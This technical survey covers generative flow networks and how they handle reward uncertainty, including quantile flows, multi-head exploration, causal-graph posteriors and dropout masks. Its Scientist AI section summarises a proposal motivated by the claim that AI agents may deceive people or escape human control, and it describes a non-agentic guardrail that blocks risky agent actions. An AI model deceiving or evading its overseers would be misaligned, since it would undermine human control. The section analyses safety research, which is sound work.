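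As evidence, the researchers trained the network on five different proxies and found that those with lower rewards often produced more diverse paths. For the 2021 crisis, the proxy with the lowest average reward gave the highest diversity. The pattern is weaker for 2008, when a random forest gave both less reward and less diversity than the neural network. More importantly, diversity doesn't show that the paths are accurate, because a proxy that gives nearly everything the same score will produce diverse samples whether or not its scores are right. The better evidence is that the riskiest generated paths had average correlations of about 0.25 to 0.43 with what really happened, and that two reinforcement-learning methods did worse in two of the three crises. Fluorescent proteins are a counterexample, because the flow network failed there despite proportional sampling.

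### Quantile flows

Jain and colleagues reduce each candidate's uncertainty to a single number before training. In *Distributional GFlowNets with Quantile Flows*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) instead keep a distribution of possible rewards inside the flow network. They assume that an object's reward varies from one visit to the next.

An ordinary flow network handles such a reward in a way that nobody chose. The usual losses compare logarithms, so the network learns the average of the log reward, and Zhang and colleagues prove that it ends up sampling in proportion to

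exp( E[ log R(x) ] ),

which is the geometric mean of the reward. Suppose a risky object pays 2.6 with probability 0.7 and 0.1 with probability 0.3. Its expected reward is 1.85, but its geometric mean is only about 0.98. Ordinary training therefore penalises variation, by an amount that the user can't control.

A quantile flow network learns a distribution for the flow through each action instead of a single number. It takes any number u between 0 and 1 as an extra input and outputs the quantile Q(u), the value that the flow falls below with probability u. For example, the flow falls below Q(0.1) 10% of the time.

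Training still requires inflow to equal outflow at every partial object, but both are now distributions. Adding distributions is normally slow. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that all flows rise and fall together, in which case the u-quantile of a sum is the sum of the u-quantiles. The loss compares inflow and outflow quantiles in pairs, using several random values of u for each. It penalises overestimates and underestimates unequally, depending on u, which is the standard way to train a network to predict a quantile instead of an average.

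To generate an object, the sampler averages the quantiles of each available action and draws an action in proportion to the averages. This gives risk-neutral sampling by expected reward. For risk-sensitive sampling, it first passes u through a distortion function g:

P(action) ∝ ∫₀¹ Q_action( g(u) ) du

With g(u) = 0.1u, the integral covers only the lowest tenth of the distribution and equals the average of the worst 10% of outcomes, known as the conditional value at risk (CVaR). The risky object above has a reward of 0.1 in 30% of cases, so every outcome in its worst tenth is 0.1, and the network uses 0.1 as its reward. If the only alternative is an object whose reward is always 2.6, an ideal risk-neutral sampler produces the risky object 42% of the time and an ideal CVaR sampler 4%.

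In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a sampler moves through a grid with eight positions along each of two or four dimensions, and the reward is highest in regions near the corners. Some of these regions are risky. Stopping in one gives a reward of 0.1 with probability 30% and the normal reward, 2.6 or 0.6, otherwise. Samplers that used the worst 10% of rewards (CVaR) or a milder risk-averse distortion entered the risky regions less often than the others and still found all the safe ones. CVaR avoided risk the most. Ordinary training and risk-neutral quantile flows entered the risky regions about equally often, although the geometric mean should have made ordinary training more cautious.

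Quantile flows also did well when rewards were deterministic. On larger grids, 120-bit sequences and molecules, they found more high-reward regions than earlier flow networks, or found them sooner. Deterministic rewards carry no risk to avoid, so these gains are evidence of better training rather than a benefit from uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues suggest that learning a whole distribution gives the network a richer signal and discourages overfitting.

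The randomness in the risky grid is aleatoric. However often the sampler visits a risky region, the next visit still has a 30% chance of giving a reward of 0.1, so the spread of a perfectly trained network's quantiles would not shrink with more visits. The spread also doesn't measure uncertainty about regions the network never visited, because the quantiles there are extrapolated from other regions.

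The same method could represent epistemic uncertainty if the random rewards came from a posterior. Each time the network reached an object during training, the reward could be the prediction of one member of a proxy ensemble. The learned distribution would then reflect disagreement among proxies, and g would adjust for risk at each step of sampling. Zhang and colleagues note that propagating reward distributions through the network would make sense when rewards are estimated from data, but their experiments don't include this case.

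### A flow network that takes the risk level as an input

An adjustment built into the reward usually has to be chosen before training. A chemist who wants to use both λ = −1 and λ = 0 could train a separate network for each. In *Risk-Sensitive Reward Composition for Conditional GFlowNets*, Ribeiro dos Santos and Pöhner (2026) instead train one network that takes the risk settings as an input.

The motivation is that a protein changes shape, and a drug may have to bind to several of those shapes. Each candidate drug therefore has a score for each shape, and simulations estimate how much time the protein spends in each one. The natural reward is the average score weighted by those times, but the estimated times contain errors, and a candidate can have a high average even if it fails completely on one shape.

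They make the reward more cautious with two settings. The tail share α sets how much of the weight counts, starting from the worst scores. With α = 1 the reward is the ordinary average, and with α = 0.5 it is the average over the worst half. The radius ρ expresses distrust of the weights: the reward is the lowest value that any set of weights within distance ρ of the stated ones would give. Together,

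Φ(a) = min over v within ρ of w of CVaR_α(a; v),

where a is the list of scores, w the stated weights and v the alternative weights.

Ribeiro dos Santos and Pöhner give an example with three shapes weighted 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Candidate A scores 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10, and candidate B scores 0.62, 0.60 and 0.58. The ordinary averages are 0.72 for A and 0.60 for B. The worst half of A's weight averages 0.50 (0.25 at a score of 0.10 and 0.25 at 0.90), while B's worst half averages 0.59. Distrusting the weights alone has a similar effect. If up to 0.3 of the weight may move between shapes, A's worst case is a shift from the first shape to the third, which lowers its average to about 0.47, while B's stays at 0.59. Either kind of caution therefore ranks B above A. Changing the power to which the reward is raised cannot reverse the ranking, because it preserves the order of the candidates.

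Training covers many combinations of α, ρ and other settings, such as the exponent on the reward, and the network learns the sampling distribution for each. Afterwards a user can change the level of caution without retraining, as long as the new values lie within the trained range. To check this, Ribeiro dos Santos and Pöhner kept some settings, and a margin around them, out of training. They used synthetic problems with 1,024 to 65,536 objects, small enough to compute the exact target distribution.

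The measure of error on the held-out settings was the total difference between the network's probabilities and the target, divided by the error a perfect sampler would show in a finite sample. The limit, set in advance, was 3. The ratio was 0.37 when the reward varied smoothly, 0.60 when the scores were combined in groups, 1.7 when a bad score on certain shapes disqualified a candidate, and 2.7 when candidates had to clear a minimum overall score, which excluded most of the space. One network therefore covered the whole range, but less accurately than networks trained for a single setting, which beat it by factors of 1.4 to 3.4 with the same amount of computation.

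Caution also shifted the target distribution towards candidates that met every requirement. In the problem with a minimum score, these candidates made up 5.8% of the distribution under the ordinary average and 60.3% under the best cautious setting. In the other problems, their share was two to three times as high as under the ordinary average. However, a candidate does well on this measure if it has no weak score, and the cautious settings are designed to find such candidates. The most extreme worst-case setting also did about as well, with 60.1% in the problem with a minimum score, so fine-tuning the level of caution added little on this measure compared with using the worst case.

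The training data mattered as much as the reward when good candidates were rare, because a risk adjustment has no effect on regions that training never reaches. A network that trained only on its own samples found 17% of the good regions in the problem with a minimum score. In some runs it settled on excluded candidates, which all have the same tiny reward, and adjusted its learned total Z to match. Its loss on its own samples was then zero, although it had learned nothing useful. When half of the training objects were random, the network found 99.8% of the good regions.

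The uncertainty in ρ is epistemic, since longer simulations would give better estimates of the weights, but the user specifies it rather than estimating it with a model. In principle, the scores could be five proxies' predictions of the same property, weighted by the proxies' posterior probabilities, and the formula would then penalise disagreement among them. The experiments use artificial scores with a range of values for ρ, so they don't show whether a real ensemble's disagreement would be accurate enough to be useful. Giving the network the amount of noise in the scores as another input failed. Errors rose to 3.2 and 5.0 times those of a perfect sampler in the two problems with exclusions, and in the problem with a minimum score, even a network trained directly on the exact distribution missed the limit.

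### Errors in the reward matter most where the reward is low

All of these methods replace the true reward with an estimate, and both μ and σ may be wrong. In *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior*, Yu (2025) bounds how much such errors can increase the training loss. The bound uses a variant of trajectory balance,

L(τ) = ( Z · P_F(τ) / R(x) − 1 )²,

which measures the relative error directly, while the usual loss squares a difference of logarithms. If the reward of each object contains an error ε(x), then

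expected increase in loss ≤ ( Z² / R_min⁴ ) · E[ ε(x)² ],

where Z is the total reward and R_min is the smallest reward of any object. If Z stays about the same, halving the smallest reward makes the bound 16 times as large.

The loss depends on relative error. An error of 0.05 changes a reward of 1 by 5% and a reward of 0.1 by 50%. If a network can produce only two objects, with these rewards, it should produce the low-reward one 9.1% of the time. Adding 0.05 to the high reward changes that to 8.7%, while adding 0.05 to the low one changes it to 13.0%. Most spaces contain far more poor objects than good ones, so if their rewards are slightly overestimated, poor objects can together make up a large part of the samples, even though the effect of each one is small.

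The fourth power overstates the effect of reward errors on a network that is already well trained. Its P_F(τ) is close to R(x)/Z, and substituting this into the loss gives an increase of about ε²/R² for each object, which is still much larger for low rewards. Another theorem in the same paper bounds the drift in the distribution of finished objects, and the bound depends on 1/R_min², consistent with this estimate. Yu's results are theoretical, and the drift theorem assumes that errors are independent and average to zero. A proxy that overrates a family of fluorescent proteins violates both assumptions.

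Yu draws several practical recommendations from the bounds, and at least two of them have limits. One is to multiply all rewards by a constant to raise R_min, which helps only if the errors stay the same size. Multiplying a proxy's predictions by ten also multiplies its errors by ten, so the bound doesn't change.

Another option is to add a small constant to every reward. This reduces the sensitivity but changes the target distribution. Suppose one good object has reward 1 and a thousand poor ones have reward 0.001 each, so the network produces the good object half of the time. Adding 0.01 to every reward cuts the good object's share to about 8%.

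A penalty for uncertainty (negative λ) moves the adjusted rewards of uncertain objects towards zero, where errors have the largest relative effect. In the opening example, y has an adjusted reward of 0.2 under cautious sampling (λ = −1) and 0.8 under exploratory sampling (λ = 1). If the ensemble's estimate of σ for y is off by 0.05, the adjusted reward changes by 25% at λ = −1 but only by about 6% at λ = 1. Cautious sampling therefore needs a more accurate estimate of uncertainty than exploratory sampling does, at least for the objects it penalises most.

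### Uncertainty fixed at training time

A network trained on μ + λσ learns only the sum, so we can't recover the mean and standard deviation from it. With λ = 1, an object with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has the same adjusted reward as one with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The network produces both equally often, and its probabilities don't show that the proxies disagree much more about the second. The flow at a partial object adds up the adjusted rewards of all the finished objects it could lead to, which hides the difference further.

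The network can't revise its uncertainty while sampling either. In the peptide task, each round draws its whole batch of candidates from one fixed policy, so nothing learned from the first candidate can influence the last. New measurements affect sampling only after the five proxies have been retrained and the flow network has trained for another 10,000 steps. By the test set out at the start of the report, the method uses uncertainty in training, because new disagreement among the proxies would not change any sampling step.

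The two more flexible designs relax this only partly. A quantile flow network keeps a spread for every action and can use it at each step, but it learned that spread in training. The network of Ribeiro dos Santos and Pöhner lets a user request more caution between samples, but it can't use new evidence about the scores until it is retrained. Keeping several policies and choosing among them, as posteriors over policies allow, would preserve the disagreement until sampling. With a single adjusted policy, the proxies can still score a finished peptide and show how much they disagree about it, but only after the sampler has selected every action.

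## Flow networks that draw a policy or a hypothesis before generating

A flow network can apply per-sample commitment by keeping several policies, drawing one at random for each object, and following it from the empty object to the finished one. *Thompson Sampling for Improved Exploration in GFlowNets* introduced TS-GFN, which does this during training.

A large space has far more trajectories than a flow network can train on, so researchers must choose among them. In principle, the trajectories can come from any policy that gives every trajectory some chance, not just the network's own. Researchers usually add randomness by raising the policy's temperature or occasionally taking a random action. An earlier method, GAFN, gives the network a bonus for reaching states it has seldom visited. These methods spread the search over the whole space, including regions the network has already learned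 well. TS-GFN tries to concentrate the search on regions where plausible policies differ.

### Several policies in one network

TS-GFN's policy network has a shared body and K output layers, called heads. Each head gives its own probabilities for the next action. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw one of the heads, each with probability 1/K.
2. Build a whole object with that head and look up its reward.
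3. Toss a biased coin for every head to decide whether it will train on this trajectory.
4. Adjust the selected heads and the shared body to reduce the trajectory balance loss.

The coin tosses are a version of the bootstrap, a statistical method that estimates uncertainty by fitting the same model to random subsets of the data. One experiment used 100 heads, and each trajectory had a 27.4% chance of training any given head, so it trained about 27 of them on average.

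The heads also differ because TS-GFN adds the outputs of a prior network to their scores. The prior network is a smaller copy of the policy network, with random weights that never change. The trained weights can compensate for these random outputs where there is plenty of training data, so the heads come to agree there but still disagree where data is scarce.

All the heads share one backward policy, P_B, which gives the probability of each step in taking an object apart. Otherwise they could disagree for reasons unrelated to the reward. Suppose the only possible object consists of pieces A and B, which the network can add in either order. If the backward policy removes B first 80% of the time, the forward policy has to add A first 80% of the time. A second head whose backward policy removes B first 30% of the time would also produce the object correctly, but the two heads would disagree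 about the first step however long they trained. In the grid experiment below, a version with separate backward policies learned more slowly and ended further from the target distribution.

The first experiment used a 64 by 64 grid. The reward was a sum of many sine and cosine waves, so it had many peaks and was hard to predict in one part of the grid from another. Over five runs of 400,000 trajectories, TS-GFN approached the target distribution faster than the other exploration methods, and its results varied very little between runs. An automatic search tried 100 settings for each method, so all were tuned with equal effort. For the simple methods, it selected almost no added randomness, with a temperature of 1.05 (1 leaves the policy unchanged) and a random action about once in 200 steps.

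The second experiment was to find hidden target strings among all 120-bit strings, where strings closer to a target earned a higher reward. TS-GFN found 60% more targets than ordinary sampling from the network, raising the temperature or taking random actions, and it also beat GAFN. It needed only about 15% more computation than earlier approaches, because the heads share most of the network. Neither experiment tested the design without the prior network or without the coin tosses, so it isn't clear which part produced the gains.

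In both tasks, looking up the reward of a finished object gives its exact value. The heads disagree only because training is incomplete, and with enough trajectories they should all converge to the same policy. If the reward instead came from a proxy that wrongly rated a family of proteins as fluorescent, every head would learn to produce those proteins, and the heads' agreement would not reveal the proxy's mistake.

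The heads would represent uncertainty about the reward only if each trained on a different plausible reward, such as the predictions of one member of a proxy ensemble. They would then converge to different policies. Because they would still share a backward policy, any disagreement left after full training would come from the rewards. TS-GFN doesn't train its heads this way. Their disagreement affects which objects it builds during training, but disappears once it is fully trained.

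### A random index instead of separate heads

Muhammad and Lahlou use an epinet, a small added network that comes from the work on epistemic neural networks by Osband and colleagues. It is meant to avoid the cost of an ensemble. The epinet receives a list of random numbers z₁, z₂ and so on, called the epistemic index, and turns one policy into a whole family of policies:

score of an action = base score + Σⱼ zⱼ · (learned part j + fixed random part j)

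Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each zⱼ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and each new draw of z gives a slightly different policy. The fixed random part plays the same role as TS-GFN's prior network. The epinet takes features from the base network as input, but training the epinet doesn't change those features.

Suppose a state has two actions, both with a base score of 0, and the index is a single number z that multiplies the sum of the epinet's two parts. If that sum is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, the first action has a probability of 0.73 when z is 1 and 0.27 when z is −1. After enough training, the learned part can cancel the random part. The sum is then 0 and the probability is 0.5 for every z, so the only randomness left is what the policy is meant to have.

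The basic version, ENN-GFN, draws z once and keeps it for a whole trajectory, which is per-sample commitment. ENN-GFN-Enhanced picks one component of the fixed random part at random, instead of using the weighted sum of the components. Muhammad and Lahlou intend this to resemble drawing one policy from a posterior, but their pseudocode picks a new component at every step, so a trajectory doesn't follow one policy throughout. The learned part also doesn't receive the pick as an input, so it can't cancel the specific component picked. Some of the variation therefore probably remains, like ordinary noise, however long the network trains.

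They tested both versions on grids where the reward is between 1 and 4 in regions near the corners and close to zero everywhere else. A network that starts in one corner has to cross a large area with almost no reward to reach the regions near the other corners.

| Grid | Reward elsewhere | Trajectories | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 0.0001 | 100,000 | Both epinet versions found all four rewarding regions |
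| 8 × 8 | 0.001 | 16,000 | The enhanced version found all four soonest |
| 16 × 16 | 0.001 | 32,000 | The enhanced version found all four; ENN-GFN did about as badly as an ordinary flow network |
| 64 × 64 | 0.00001 | 200,000 | The enhanced version's error was 10% lower than an ordinary network's |
| 128 × 128 | 0.00001 | 200,000 | Both epinet versions' errors were about 6% lower |

Both versions also learned two four-dimensional grids faster and more accurately than the alternatives. The small grids mainly test speed, because the ordinary network also learns them with more samples.

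On the two largest grids, all the networks probably remained far from the target distribution, even though the reported distances from it are tiny. On the 64 by 64 grid, these are 0.0004 for the ordinary network and 0.00036 for the enhanced version. They are probably averages over the grid's 4,096 cells, since with this many samples even a perfect sampler would show a larger total distance by chance. The totals would then be about 1.6 and 1.5, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 2 means that the distributions don't overlap at all.

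Another test added an epinet to a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models, and trained it to write balanced strings of parentheses. Among 16,000 samples, the number of different correct strings rose from 207 to 260 for length 16 and from 120 to 135 for length 32. There are 1,430 correct strings of length 16, and a perfect sampler would find practically all of them in 16,000 attempts, so the model still missed most of them even with the epinet.

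The comparison with Thompson sampling is even weaker. Muhammad and Lahlou call their TS-GFN baseline simplified. It has no coin tosses or prior network, and each trajectory trains only the head that produced it. With 100 heads, each head would learn from about 1% of the trajectories, compared with about 27% in the original grid experiment. So the results don't show that an epinet explores better than the original TS-GFN. The epinet also has the same limit as TS-GFN, because it trains every version of the policy on a single known reward.

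### Exploring without a posterior

A sampler can detect its own errors without comparing plausible policies if the reward of any finished object is known. *Avoid What You Know* (Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues, 2026) trains two flow networks together. The main network learns the target distribution, and an exploring network searches for objects that the main network samples too rarely.

The method compares an object's reward R(x) with the reward implied by the main network, which is its learned total reward Z times its probability of producing x. If the implied reward is at least αR(x), the explorer should avoid the object. For example, if Z is 10 and an object's reward is 1, the correct probability is 0.1. With α = 0.2, the explorer should avoid the object once the main network's probability of producing it reaches 0.02, a fifth of the correct value.

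The explorer's loss for a trajectory τ that ends in x is

L(τ) = ( log ( Z′ · P′_F(τ) / ( R(x)^β · P′_B(τ | x) ) + c ) )²,

where the primes mark the explorer's own total and policies, and c is 1 if it should avoid the object and 0 otherwise. When c is 0, this is the ordinary trajectory balance loss with the reward raised to the power β. When c is 1, the loss is zero only if the explorer's probability for the trajectory is zero, since log(0 + 1) = 0. In most of the experiments β is 0.25, which evens out the rewards and makes the explorer less likely to fix on a few of the best objects.

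The main network trains on trajectories from both networks, with a weight of Z/(Z + Z′) on its own. Once the main network covers the whole target, the explorer has nothing left to find, and Dall'Antonia and colleagues prove that Z′ is then zero if α is at most 1. The main network then trains only on its own samples.

On grids, bit strings, packing problems and other standard tasks, this method generally found good objects faster or matched the target better than three alternatives. One added random actions, and the other two trained an exploring network with a different reward. The largest gain was in designing antimicrobial peptides of up to 10 amino acids, where over 15 runs it found roughly ten times as many distinct high-scoring peptides. Most of the other tasks had only three runs. None of the comparisons included TS-GFN or an epinet, so there is no direct evidence on whether measuring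 errors works better than measuring disagreement.

The two methods also use different information. The explorer can check an object only after producing it, while disagreement between heads can steer a sampler towards objects that no head has generated yet. But checking depends on a trustworthy reward. In the peptide task the reward came from a classifier, and a peptide had a "high score" if the classifier gave it at least a 95% chance of working against one of five microbes. A faster search of this kind is also quicker to find peptides that the classifier wrongly scores highly.

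### Drawing causal graphs from a posterior

A flow network can also represent epistemic uncertainty through the objects it produces. If each object is a hypothesis and its reward is proportional to its posterior probability, a perfectly trained network draws hypotheses from the posterior. *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022) applies this to Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows between variables, in which the probability of each variable depends only on the variables that point to it. The arrows can represent causes, and they cannot form a loop.

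The reward of a graph G, given data D, is

R(G) = P(G) · P(D | G)

P(G) is the graph's prior probability, and P(D | G) is the probability of the data under the graph, averaged over the possible strengths of its arrows. Their product is proportional to the posterior P(G | D) by Bayes' rule. Calculating the posterior itself would require dividing by the sum of these products over all graphs, and five variables already allow 29,281 graphs. A flow network can skip this sum because its rewards only have to be in the right proportion to one another.

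DAG-GFlowNet starts with a graph that has no arrows. At each step it adds one arrow or stops, and a mask blocks any arrow that is already there or would close a loop. The arrows of a graph can be added in any order, so a graph with five arrows can be built in 5! = 120 ways, and one with k arrows in k! ways. Flow networks can handle this repetition. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), a thesis on the method, calls flow networks an ideal fit for this problem because a graph can be divided into its arrows. Training takes a manageable amount of computation because the logarithm of the reward is a sum with one term for each variable, so adding an arrow that points to B changes only B's term.

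With two variables, A and B, there are three graphs: no arrow, A → B and B → A. Suppose their rewards are 1, 2 and 2. The network then draws them 20%, 40% and 40% of the time. The probability that changing A would change B is therefore 40%, the share of graphs with an arrow from A to B. The last two graphs have the same reward because they fit observational data equally well. More of that data wouldn't distinguish them, but an experiment that changes A and records B would, so the uncertainty about the arrow's direction is epistemic.

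Here, unlike with generated peptides, the variety of the samples is a direct expression of ignorance about which graph is right.

To check the samples, Deleu and colleagues calculated the exact posterior for 20 random graphs with five variables, using 100 observations for each. The network's probabilities for arrows, paths between variables and other graph features correlated strongly with the exact ones. On problems with 20 variables, which are too large for an exact calculation, the network recovered the true graph about as well as the established methods. The same was true for 50 variables, but its results varied more, which Deleu and colleagues attribute partly to the network not fitting its training target closely enough.

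Two of the six methods that Deleu and colleagues compare it with are versions of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). They move between graphs by small changes and can take a long time to get from one group of plausible graphs to another. A flow network builds every graph from scratch, so its samples are independent.

DAG-GFlowNet's results were less impressive on measurements of 11 proteins in 853 immune cells. Its arrows scored 0.541 against a reference diagram by biologists, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Six other methods scored between 0.479 and 0.548, so none of the seven did much better than chance. The reference diagram may be incomplete. Another measure counts the arrows one would have to add, remove or reverse to match the reference. DAG-GFlowNet needed 22.9 changes on average, and the best method, BCD Nets, needed 18.1. But the reference has 17 arrows, so an empty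 graph would need only 17 changes and beat every method. BCD Nets did well because it drew few arrows.

The better evidence from this experiment is the variety of the sampled graphs, which matters because the samples are supposed to represent uncertainty. BCD Nets produced only two different graphs in 1,000 samples. DAG-GFlowNet, like the MCMC methods, covered many plausible graphs, including different graphs that fit the data equally well.

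Deleu and colleagues report that training becomes harder as data accumulate, because the posterior becomes very concentrated and a single arrow can change the reward enormously. If one graph makes every observation 1% more probable than another graph, that graph is 2.7 times as probable after 100 observations, but more than 10²³ times as probable after 5,400. They can't simply shrink these differences, since that would change the posterior the network is supposed to learn.

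A second protein experiment had 5,400 observations, some from cells that researchers had treated to change particular proteins. DAG-GFlowNet scored 0.700 at recovering the graph's arrows, above an MCMC method's 0.665 but well below the exact posterior's 0.816. The approach works best when data are scarce, which is also when epistemic uncertainty is large.

The trained network treats the data and the prior as fixed, so new observations require more training. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues use their surrogate to study how such a policy shifts when its reward changes. DAG-GFlowNet also draws only the arrows, without their strengths. *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (2023) extends the approach to a single flow network that draws both, so each sample is a complete model of the variables. Drawing one of these models and using it to generate a whole dataset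 would be per-sample commitment with a hypothesis in place of a policy.

### Drawing parts of a neural network

In a neural network, a hypothesis corresponds to a setting of the weights or a choice of which units to use. Ordinary dropout switches units off independently and at random, regardless of the data. *GFlowOut* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2022) trains a flow network to choose which units to switch off. The flow network builds a mask, a list with a zero for each unit that is off and a one for each unit that is on.

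The flow network draws the mask one layer at a time, and each layer's mask can depend on those of earlier layers. During training, a mask's reward is its prior probability multiplied by the probability the masked network gives the correct label. Masks that lead to good predictions are therefore drawn more often. New inputs come without labels, so a second mask generator learns to imitate the first without using them. To make a prediction, GFlowOut draws several masks from this second generator and averages the resulting predictions.

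The method has two versions. In the main one, the mask depends on the input, so the network can drop different units for different images. The other, ID-GFlowOut, uses the same distribution of masks for all inputs. Only ID-GFlowOut is a posterior over models in the usual sense. Its reward includes the whole dataset, so its distribution should narrow as data accumulate. In the main version, each input has its own hidden mask, and variation between masks could remain even with unlimited data. By the definitions used here, part of that variation would be aleatoric.

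Liu and colleagues tested whether disagreement between masks indicates when an image is unlike the training data. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, two collections of images of everyday objects, then mixed in photographs of house numbers. The table gives the probability that a house number gets a higher uncertainty score than a familiar image.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
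|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dropout | 0.882 | 0.783 |
| Best other learned dropout | 0.915 | 0.812 |
| ID-GFlowOut | 0.781 | 0.819 |
| GFlowOut | 0.955 | 0.839 |
| Ensemble | 0.935 | 0.842 |

GFlowOut did about as well as an ensemble, which is a strong result for a single network. But ID-GFlowOut, the version closer to a true posterior, performed worst on CIFAR-10. GFlowOut's advantage therefore seems to come from fitting the mask to the input, and may have little to do with a better estimate of uncertainty about the model.

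The gains in accuracy were smaller. GFlowOut classified 31.0% of randomly rotated CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 30.7% for the best other learned dropout and 27.0% for ordinary dropout. In a larger model that answered questions about pictures, GFlowOut reached 50.3% accuracy on noisy pictures, against 50.2% for the best competing method, and was slightly behind on clean ones. GFlowOut was also tested on predicting deaths in intensive care, with 4,500 patients from one hospital for training and 4,018 from another for testing. It scored 0.536 on a combined measure of precision and recall, and the next best method scored 0.528. The second hospital had only 147 deaths, so a difference this small is weak evidence.

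All of these tasks call for a single answer, so the question of how long to keep a mask doesn't arise. It would arise in a language model, where drawing a new mask for every token would amount to averaging over models at every step, and keeping one mask would mean generating the whole text from one model. The choice is harder with the main version of GFlowOut, because its mask depends on the input, which grows with every token in text generation.

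### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose weighing hypotheses on a much larger scale. The lead author, Yoshua Bengio, also co-wrote the first paper on flow networks and the papers on causal graphs and dropout masks. AI companies are trying to build agents, systems that plan and act on their own to achieve goals. Bengio and his co-authors argue that such agents may deceive people or escape human control. As an alternative, they describe Scientist AI, a system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.

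The system would have two components. A world model would generate theories that explain the available data, and an inference machine would use them to answer questions. Both would keep track of uncertainty. The system would average the theories' answers, weighting each by its theory's posterior probability, as a Bayesian prediction averages over a network's possible weights. It couldn't include every possible theory, so it would have to approximate the average, for example with a sample of good theories.

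Suppose somebody asks whether a new compound will damage the liver, and the system has three theories of how the compound works. Their posterior probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the risk of damage under each is 5%, 10% and 90%, respectively. Averaging these risks, weighted by probability, gives 15%, and more than half of that comes from the least likely theory. A system that kept only the most likely theory would answer 5%.

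One intended use of the Scientist AI is as a guardrail that estimates the probability that an AI agent's proposed action would cause harm, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a limit. With a limit of 10%, the guardrail would block a trial of the compound if it used the weighted answer of 15%, but would allow the trial if it used the best theory alone. The agent has already generated its proposal, so the guardrail uses epistemic uncertainty after sampling. The other proposed uses are to help scientists with their research and to help build more capable AI systems safely.

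The 2025 paper is a research plan without equations, and it doesn't report a working system. Of the flow networks above, the graph samplers come closest to the first component, since they draw explanations of data in proportion to their posterior probability. But each explanation is a graph of arrows between at most 50 variables, while a Scientist AI would need theories about medicine, software and human behaviour. It would also have to calculate how well each theory explains the data, which has no simple formula for theories that go beyond well-defined statistical models.

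The claim that the system would have no goals is questionable even if its predictions are good. A user could repeatedly ask which action is most likely to achieve some aim and then carry it out. The user and the predictor together would act as an agent, although the predictor has no aim itself. To stop the system from influencing the events it predicts, Bengio and colleagues propose asking it about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect. That should make little difference to a question about a molecule, but an election forecast could be right about the imagined world and wrong about the real one, where voters read the forecast.

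They also expect a Scientist AI to become safer and more accurate with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computation brings the system closer to it. But this solution is only as good as the prior and the set of theories the system can express. If every theory it considers is wrong in the same way, more computation will bring it closer to a confident mistake, just as more training brings all of TS-GFN's heads closer to the same policy for a mistaken reward. The best solution may also be hard to reach. Deleu and colleagues found that adding data made the posterior more informative but also harder for their network to learn, and a Scientist AI would have to learn from far more data than 5,400 protein measurements.

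## A polynomial surrogate for an uncertain flow network, and the sampler proposed for it

A flow network is trained on a single reward, so its policy would change if new data changed that reward. The direct way to measure how much is to train another network for every plausible reward. In *Surrogate-based quantification of policy uncertainty in generative flow networks*, Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Manson-Sawko and colleagues (2025) instead train an ensemble of networks on different versions of the reward, fit a polynomial to their policies, and use it to predict the policies of thousands more networks without training them. In a later revision, they added experiments from chemistry and biology and proposed a sampler that would evaluate the polynomial at every step of generation.

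### Fitting the polynomial

The procedure has six steps:

1. Make many plausible versions of the reward, for example by training each proxy on a different part of the data.
2. Train a separate flow network on each version.
3. Compress each reward to a few numbers, its coordinates m₁, m₂ and so on.
4. Choose one trajectory, and record the probabilities that every network gives to the possible actions at each of its steps.
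5. Fit polynomials that predict these probabilities from the coordinates.
6. Draw new coordinates at random and evaluate the polynomials.

The reward function must be compressed because it is too large to put into a polynomial. In the chemistry experiment, for example, each proxy's output is a list of 500 numbers. The usual tool is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the reward functions vary most and describes each one by its position along them. If the proxies mainly disagree about whether one group of ingredients works better than another, a single coordinate can capture most of that disagreement.

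A polynomial can take any value, but probabilities have to lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The revised method therefore predicts log-ratios. With K possible actions, it takes the last one as a reference and fits

yₖ = log( pₖ / p_K )

for each of the others. Softmax then turns the predicted log-ratios back into probabilities. When there are only two actions, the log-ratio is the log-odds of the first one, so a value of 0 means a probability of 0.5 and a value of 2 means 0.88.

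The first version of the paper used log( p / (1 − p) ) for each action separately and converted back with softmax, which doesn't undo that transformation. Even with a perfect fit, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would come back as about 0.60, 0.26 and 0.15. The revision fixes this by using log-ratios.

Statisticians call this kind of surrogate a polynomial chaos expansion. The name goes back to a 1938 paper by Norbert Wiener and has nothing to do with chaotic systems. The number of terms depends on the number of coordinates d and the degree p, the largest number of coordinates that the polynomial multiplies together in one term:

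number of terms = (d + p)! / (d! p!)

A degree-3 polynomial in five coordinates has 8! / (5! 3!) = 56 terms: 1 constant, 5 single coordinates, 15 products of two coordinates and 35 products of three, where a coordinate may repeat within a product. With ten coordinates it has 286.

The fit must determine one coefficient per term, and each trained network supplies one data point for each action and step. A polynomial with 56 coefficients therefore requires at least 56 networks. With fewer networks, infinitely many polynomials fit the data equally well. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues use ridge regression, which selects one of these polynomials by penalising large coefficients, so the choice among them comes from the penalty and not from the data.

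### Reading Sobol indices off the coefficients

The terms are Hermite polynomials, which statisticians scale so that, if the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, the terms are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The variance of the log-ratio is then the sum of the squared coefficients, leaving out the constant. Suppose the log-odds of an action are

0.5 + 1.2m₁ + 0.5m₂ + 0.4m₁m₂

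The variance is 1.44 + 0.25 + 0.16 = 1.85. Acting alone, m₁ accounts for 78% of it and m₂ for 14%. The remaining 9% comes from the product m₁m₂, which statisticians call an interaction, because the effect of one coordinate depends on the value of the other. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

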